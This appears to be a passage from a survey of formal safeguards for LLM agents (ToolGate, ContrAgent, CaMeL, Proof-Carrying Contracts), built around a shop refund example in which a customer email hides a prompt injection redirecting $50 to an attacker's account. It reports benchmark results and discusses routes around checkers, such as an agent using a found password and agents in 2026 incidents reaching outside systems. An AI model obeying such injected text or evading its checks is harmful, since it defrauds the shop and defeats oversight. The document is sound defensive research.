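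Suppose a clerk at an online shop asks an agent to handle an email from a customer whose $42 lamp arrived broken. The agent must find the order, get approval from the shop's policy service and call a refund tool with an amount and an account number. The email also contains a hidden instruction to send $50 to a different account. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads during a task redirects it.

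### ToolGate: conditions on a trusted record

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, keep a record of facts outside the model, called the trusted state. Each entry has a name, a value and a type. Each tool has a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. A tool call goes through five steps:

1. The model signals that it needs a tool and describes what for.
2. A search program finds the ten tools whose descriptions match best and ranks them.
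3. ToolGate skips any tool whose precondition is false in the current state.
4. It generates arguments for one of the remaining tools and runs it.
5. If the result satisfies the postcondition, ToolGate adds it to the state. If not, it discards the result and tries the next tool.

The refund tool's precondition could be that the state contains an order and an approval. An agent that forgot to ask for approval then couldn't call the tool. But the precondition depends only on the state, and the published algorithm tests it before the call's arguments exist, so it cannot stop a refund of $50 or one to the wrong account. The tested software may have been stricter than the published algorithm, since Liu and colleagues report that precondition checks also caught invented values.

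ToolGate checks the postcondition after the tool has run, which is too late if the tool's action can't be undone. In one published example, a weather service returns the temperature and "sunny" but no humidity. ToolGate rejects the reply and calls a second service, and the extra call does no harm. But if a refund tool sent the money and left a required field out of its reply, ToolGate would record no refund. It might then try another refund tool and pay the customer twice.

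Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that if every tool's contract is sound and the starting state satisfies a chosen invariant, every later state satisfies it too. The theorem applies to the record, not to the shop's actual bank account, and its assumptions don't include an attacker. A fact counts as "trusted" once it has passed a postcondition. For a tool that fetches email, that condition might require only a sender and some text, in which case the email with the hidden instruction would pass and count as trusted.

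ToolGate is better understood as a way to make agents more reliable. In tests with GPT-5.2 on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real online services, the average success rate was 57.0% with both precondition and postcondition checks, 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% with neither. The checks rejected 29.4% of all calls on this benchmark, most often because of invented values (8.4%) or empty results (6.3%).

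### ContrAgent: rules about the order of calls

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which checks each call against everything the agent has done so far. They use a refund as their own example. Its two rules can be written as

(no refund) until approval, and always (if refund, then amount ≤ 42).

ContrAgent translates such rules into finite automata, as Agentproof does for workflow graphs, but it reads the actual calls and their arguments as the agent makes them. An approval moves the first rule's automaton from "not yet approved" to "approved", and a refund before approval moves it to "violated".

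If the agent follows the hidden instruction and proposes a $50 refund, the second rule fails. ContrAgent blocks the call, removes it from the recorded history and reports the broken rule to the model. A $42 refund to the attacker's account would satisfy both rules, so blocking it requires a third rule that the account must match the one in the order.

Blocking can prevent an action but can't force one. Suppose the shop also requires a confirmation message after every refund. The agent can't definitively break this rule before the session ends, because it could still send the message. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send the message.

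For TaxiNet, researchers derived a monitor from a model of the aircraft, so the monitor was sufficient for safety in that model. ContrAgent's rules come from people and policy documents. A language model drafts the rules, and a person reviews a translation of them back into English. The software can detect rules that contradict each other, but nothing shows that the rules are enough to prevent harm.

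The shop gets a guarantee that no call ContrAgent recognises as a violation will run, whatever the model does and whoever has deceived it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent can recognise violations of complicated rules late, because it doesn't always detect the first call that makes a violation unavoidable. The trusted base includes the rules, the checker and the agent framework, which must report every call accurately.

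### ContrAgent's four benchmarks

Only one of the four tests used ContrAgent to control a running agent. SOPBench gives agents written procedures in seven customer-service domains, such as banking and healthcare. Some of its tasks are permitted and others are forbidden. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
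| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Its success rate on permitted tasks fell to 68%, because a checker can't make a model more capable.

ContrAgent did worse in a second experiment on SOPBench. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, and ContrAgent caught about 75% of them. They attribute the misses to gaps in the rules. It caught only 55% of 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. This is hard to reconcile with the live result of 98%, which may be too optimistic for other conditions.

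AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Here ContrAgent checked recorded runs and counted an attack as stopped if it would have blocked one of the calls. Its rule treats a value as untrusted if a tool returned it and the user never mentioned it. It blocks calls with side effects that go to an untrusted target, unless that target is on a list of legitimate ones. For GPT-4o, the results were:

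| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | – |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Trained injection detector | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |
| LlamaFirewall | 1.75% | not available | about 100 ms |

ContrAgent is hundreds or thousands of times faster than the model-based defences, but the language model that removes tools stopped more attacks and completed just as many ordinary tasks. A delay of half a second may matter little when each step of the agent takes longer than that. Xiao and colleagues also report a version with an attack success rate of 0.79%, but they derived its rules from the attacks they tested it on and describe it as a diagnostic. Even the 11.1% rate depends on information that a real deployment wouldn't have,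 because they took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions.

On the other two benchmarks, ContrAgent graded finished runs. On R-Judge, which contains 571 records of agent behaviour, it flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its combined score of 91.8% was higher than GPT-4o's 74.4% and slightly higher than the human score of about 89%, but lower than that of AgentAuditor, which uses a language model as the judge.

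On τ²-bench, the researchers checked 4,464 customer-service conversations against 37 rules. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it never did so without breaking a rule in at least one attempt. Nearly all its successful conversations broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. The share of tasks it completed in all four attempts without breaking any other rule was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

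### CaMeL: tracking where values came from

ContrAgent recognises an untrusted account number by comparing it with earlier tool outputs. If the model rewrites the number in words, the comparison can fail. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, track each value from its source instead. Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models. The first sees the clerk's request but never the email, and it writes a short program:

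```
email = get_latest_email()
number = extract(email, "order number")
order = find_order(number)
if approved(order):
    refund(order.amount, order.account)
```

The second model reads the email to carry out the `extract` step, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against a policy.

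The hidden instruction can't add a step, because the first model finished the program before the system opened the email. It can only change the order number. The shop might then refund a different order, but the money would go to the account stored with that order. If the program had taken the account from the email, a policy that accepts only accounts from the order database would have blocked the refund.

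This protection is meant to stop an attacker who controls what the tools return. It holds even if the second model falls for the attack, provided that the user's request, the interpreter, the source labels and the policy are all correct. A false statement in the email can still mislead the clerk if the agent repeats it in a summary, because that doesn't require changing any tool call.

In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some loss is unavoidable with this design, because a program written in advance can't handle a request like "do whatever the email asks". An overly strict policy would block more tasks. For example, a rule against payments influenced by the email would block even the genuine refund, because the order number came from the email.

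Among later systems, RTBAS (2025) and FIDES (2025) also restrict how information may flow between tools, and Progent (2025) lets developers program which privileges each call has. FORGE (2026) applies logical rules to the history of several agents working together. Xiao and colleagues point out that its rules can require that something happened earlier but not that something happen later.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, raise the more general concern that enforcing a policy perfectly shows only that the tool calls comply with it. Someone still has to show that every permitted call has safe consequences.

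### Proof-Carrying Contracts: a proof with every call

The PC2 framework replaces the list of permitted calls with a statement of what must remain true. The agent chooses a call and supplies a proof that the call keeps the statement true. A program called the Airlock holds the passwords for the tools, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. George Necula introduced this division of labour for software in 1997 as proof-carrying code. It relies on the fact that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

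Suppose the payment service may charge the shop a fee of up to $1. Before sending a refund, the Airlock reserves the amount plus $1. The shop's contract has two clauses: the total reserved for an order is at most $43, and every refund goes to the account in the order. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses, let v be what the agent can see, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i can pass through state s′ after starting in s. The agent has to prove, for all active states s and all s′:

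if View(s) = v, C(s) and D(i, s, s′), then C(s′).

It must also prove that the tool's model covers the call, because otherwise no s′ would exist and the statement would be vacuously true.

A $42 refund to the right account reserves $43, so the agent can prove that the refund is safe. The $50 refund would reserve $51, and no valid proof of its safety exists. If the first refund times out, the agent doesn't know whether the money was sent, but the $43 stays reserved. A second $42 refund would bring the total reserved to $86, so the Airlock would reject it, whereas ToolGate might have paid twice. The agent can also send two $20 refunds, which reserve $42 in total, because no clause limits the number of payments.

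The state may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock runs a control routine at regular intervals. This routine can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. The agent's proof must cover everything that could happen during a stated number of these control steps.

### What PC2 guarantees

The main theorem is that once a contract starts, its clauses hold at every moment until it closes, even in the middle of a call, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. A check between calls can't cover what happens during one, which is how one of Ye and Tan's agents exceeded its token budget. Under PC2, the agent would have had to prove beforehand that the call could not exceed the budget.

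A second theorem concerns how contracts end. Suppose the shop hires the agent from another company and deposits a $5 fee with the Airlock. The standard contract can end in at most one of three ways:

- It never starts, because the fee was missing or some other starting condition failed.
- The agent proves that the agreed goal holds, for example that the payment service has confirmed the refund. The Airlock then releases the fee, and the shop can't veto it.
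- The control routine ends the contract, for example because the deadline is near, and returns the fee.

If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins settlement or termination by then. The customer still isn't guaranteed to get the refund, because an agent that can't find a proof does nothing, and the payment service may fail to complete a transfer.

These results rest on seven assumptions, which Ciliberto and colleagues state explicitly:

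| Assumption | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | No error in Lean lets a false statement through |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen | A refund call raises the reserved total by at most the refund plus $1 |
| The control routine starts and keeps the contract within its clauses | Waiting for a reply never breaks a clause |
| The Airlock runs as specified | The refund that runs is the one whose proof the Airlock checked |
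| The records describe the world correctly | The payment service never charges more than the reserved amount |
| The clauses imply the protection that the parties want | Limiting the reserved total limits the shop's loss |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has no password for the payment service |

The first four are enough to show that the records always satisfy the clauses. The next two extend the result from the records to the world. The last makes the result hold for any agent, including one that is mistaken, hijacked or malicious.

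Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised PC2 in Lean 4, the current version of the proof language used in the braking case. They have published the definitions and machine-checked proofs, stating the assumptions and matching the formal results to those in the paper. Lean can confirm that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true, for example that a payment company keeps its fees below $1.

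### Reusing proofs about tools

Composition reduces the work of building the tool models. PC2 packages the tools for one service as a capability module, together with proofs that their models cover what the tools do and that their records stay accurate. For a payment module, these proofs require that the software record each instruction before sending it, never delete a record, and let nobody else send instructions. Another shop can reuse the module with a different spending limit.

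Two modules' guarantees combine if running one changes the other only in ways that the other's model allows while it waits. For instance, if the payment service emails a receipt for every refund, the mailbox module's model must allow new mail to arrive at any time. Owicki and Jones addressed this problem, called interference, for concurrent programs. The theorem covers modules with separate records, so two modules that share an account must be analysed together.

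Some conditions need judgement, such as whether the lamp in the customer's photograph is really broken. PC2 lets the parties appoint an "expert" in advance, for example a particular language model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. The Airlock can store the verdict so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets one it prefers. A valid proof then shows that the expert called the lamp broken, but the photograph may still be fake. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that presentation can influence an expert and suggest testing candidate experts on misleading examples before signing.

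### Routes around the checker

None of these designs can stop an action that never reaches the checker. If the agent finds the payment service's password in a file, it can send the $50 without a proof. PC2's developers propose running the agent in a sealed environment that has no network connection except to the company that runs its model, and no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords. In incidents disclosed in 2026, agents under test reached outside systems, so the assumption that the environment is sealed needs its own evidence.

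An agent that uses an outside company's model sends that company everything it reads, including the customer's address, through the permitted connection, even if the Airlock checks every tool call. Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties must decide whether the company may receive this information. If it may not, the model has to run on hardware that the parties control or that keeps the data confidential.

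### Harm that no rule forbids

A series of calls can cause harm even when each call is acceptable alone. For example, two $42 refunds for the same lamp both satisfy a limit of $42 per refund. Xiao and colleagues constructed four such cases, which a checker that examines one call at a time would miss because the violation depends on the order, history or number of calls. ContrAgent caught all four. But its counters cover only a single session, so a customer who opens two sessions could still get two refunds unless the shop keeps a permanent record.

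PC2 avoids this problem by limiting the total, however many calls contribute to it. But the proof covers only one agent under one contract. If two agents can refund the same order, each agent's model has to allow for what the other might do. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources to a second paper.

Harms that the rules don't cover are harder to deal with. The refund contract limits money and accounts but not messages, so the agent could promise the customer a $500 voucher or reveal another customer's address. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every call could satisfy the contract and the trip could still be useless.

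The researchers suggest using other AI agents to draft clauses, explain them in plain language and search for outcomes that the contract allows but nobody wants. For example, a person who sees a flight in May and a hotel in June will notice that a clause is missing. The researchers haven't tested this approach, and it can find only omissions that someone recognises as a problem. It also doesn't help outsiders whom a contract harms, so they suggest requiring extra approval for certain contracts.

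ContrAgent's developers concede that it detects only attacks that are visible in the structure of a tool call, and that harmful text needs a separate check. Of the AgentDojo attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others put the attacker's text in its answer. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves.

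### Legitimate work that the checks block

Rejecting unsafe calls can also stop an agent from completing its task. ContrAgent comes closest to avoiding this problem in its live test, where the average success rate fell by only one point. In healthcare, the success rate fell from 90% to 83% because the agent gave up after a blocked call, although it was allowed to try again. A task can also fail because the contract requires more than the user needs. In ToolGate's weather example, the user asked only what the weather was like, but ToolGate rejected an adequate answer because its contract required the humidity.

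PC2's overhead is unknown because the paper reports no experiments. An agent may fail to find a proof in time even when one exists, and no general procedure can decide every statement that a contract might require. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that common contract templates could reduce many proofs to familiar arithmetic or a check of finitely many cases, though they note that a single proof can still take substantial reasoning. They propose reusing results from the modules and passing harder proofs to specialised AI provers, which need not be trusted because the Airlock checks their proofs. They also say that any evaluation should count completed tasks and rejected calls as well as violations.

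A better prover won't help if the tool's model allows too many behaviors. The researchers prove that their requirement is the weakest one that guarantees safety given the models and what the agent can see. But if the payment service publishes no maximum fee, an accurate model must allow any fee, and the agent can't prove that even a one-cent refund stays within the limit. The shop then has to negotiate a maximum fee, accept an estimate as an assumption, or have a person send the refund.
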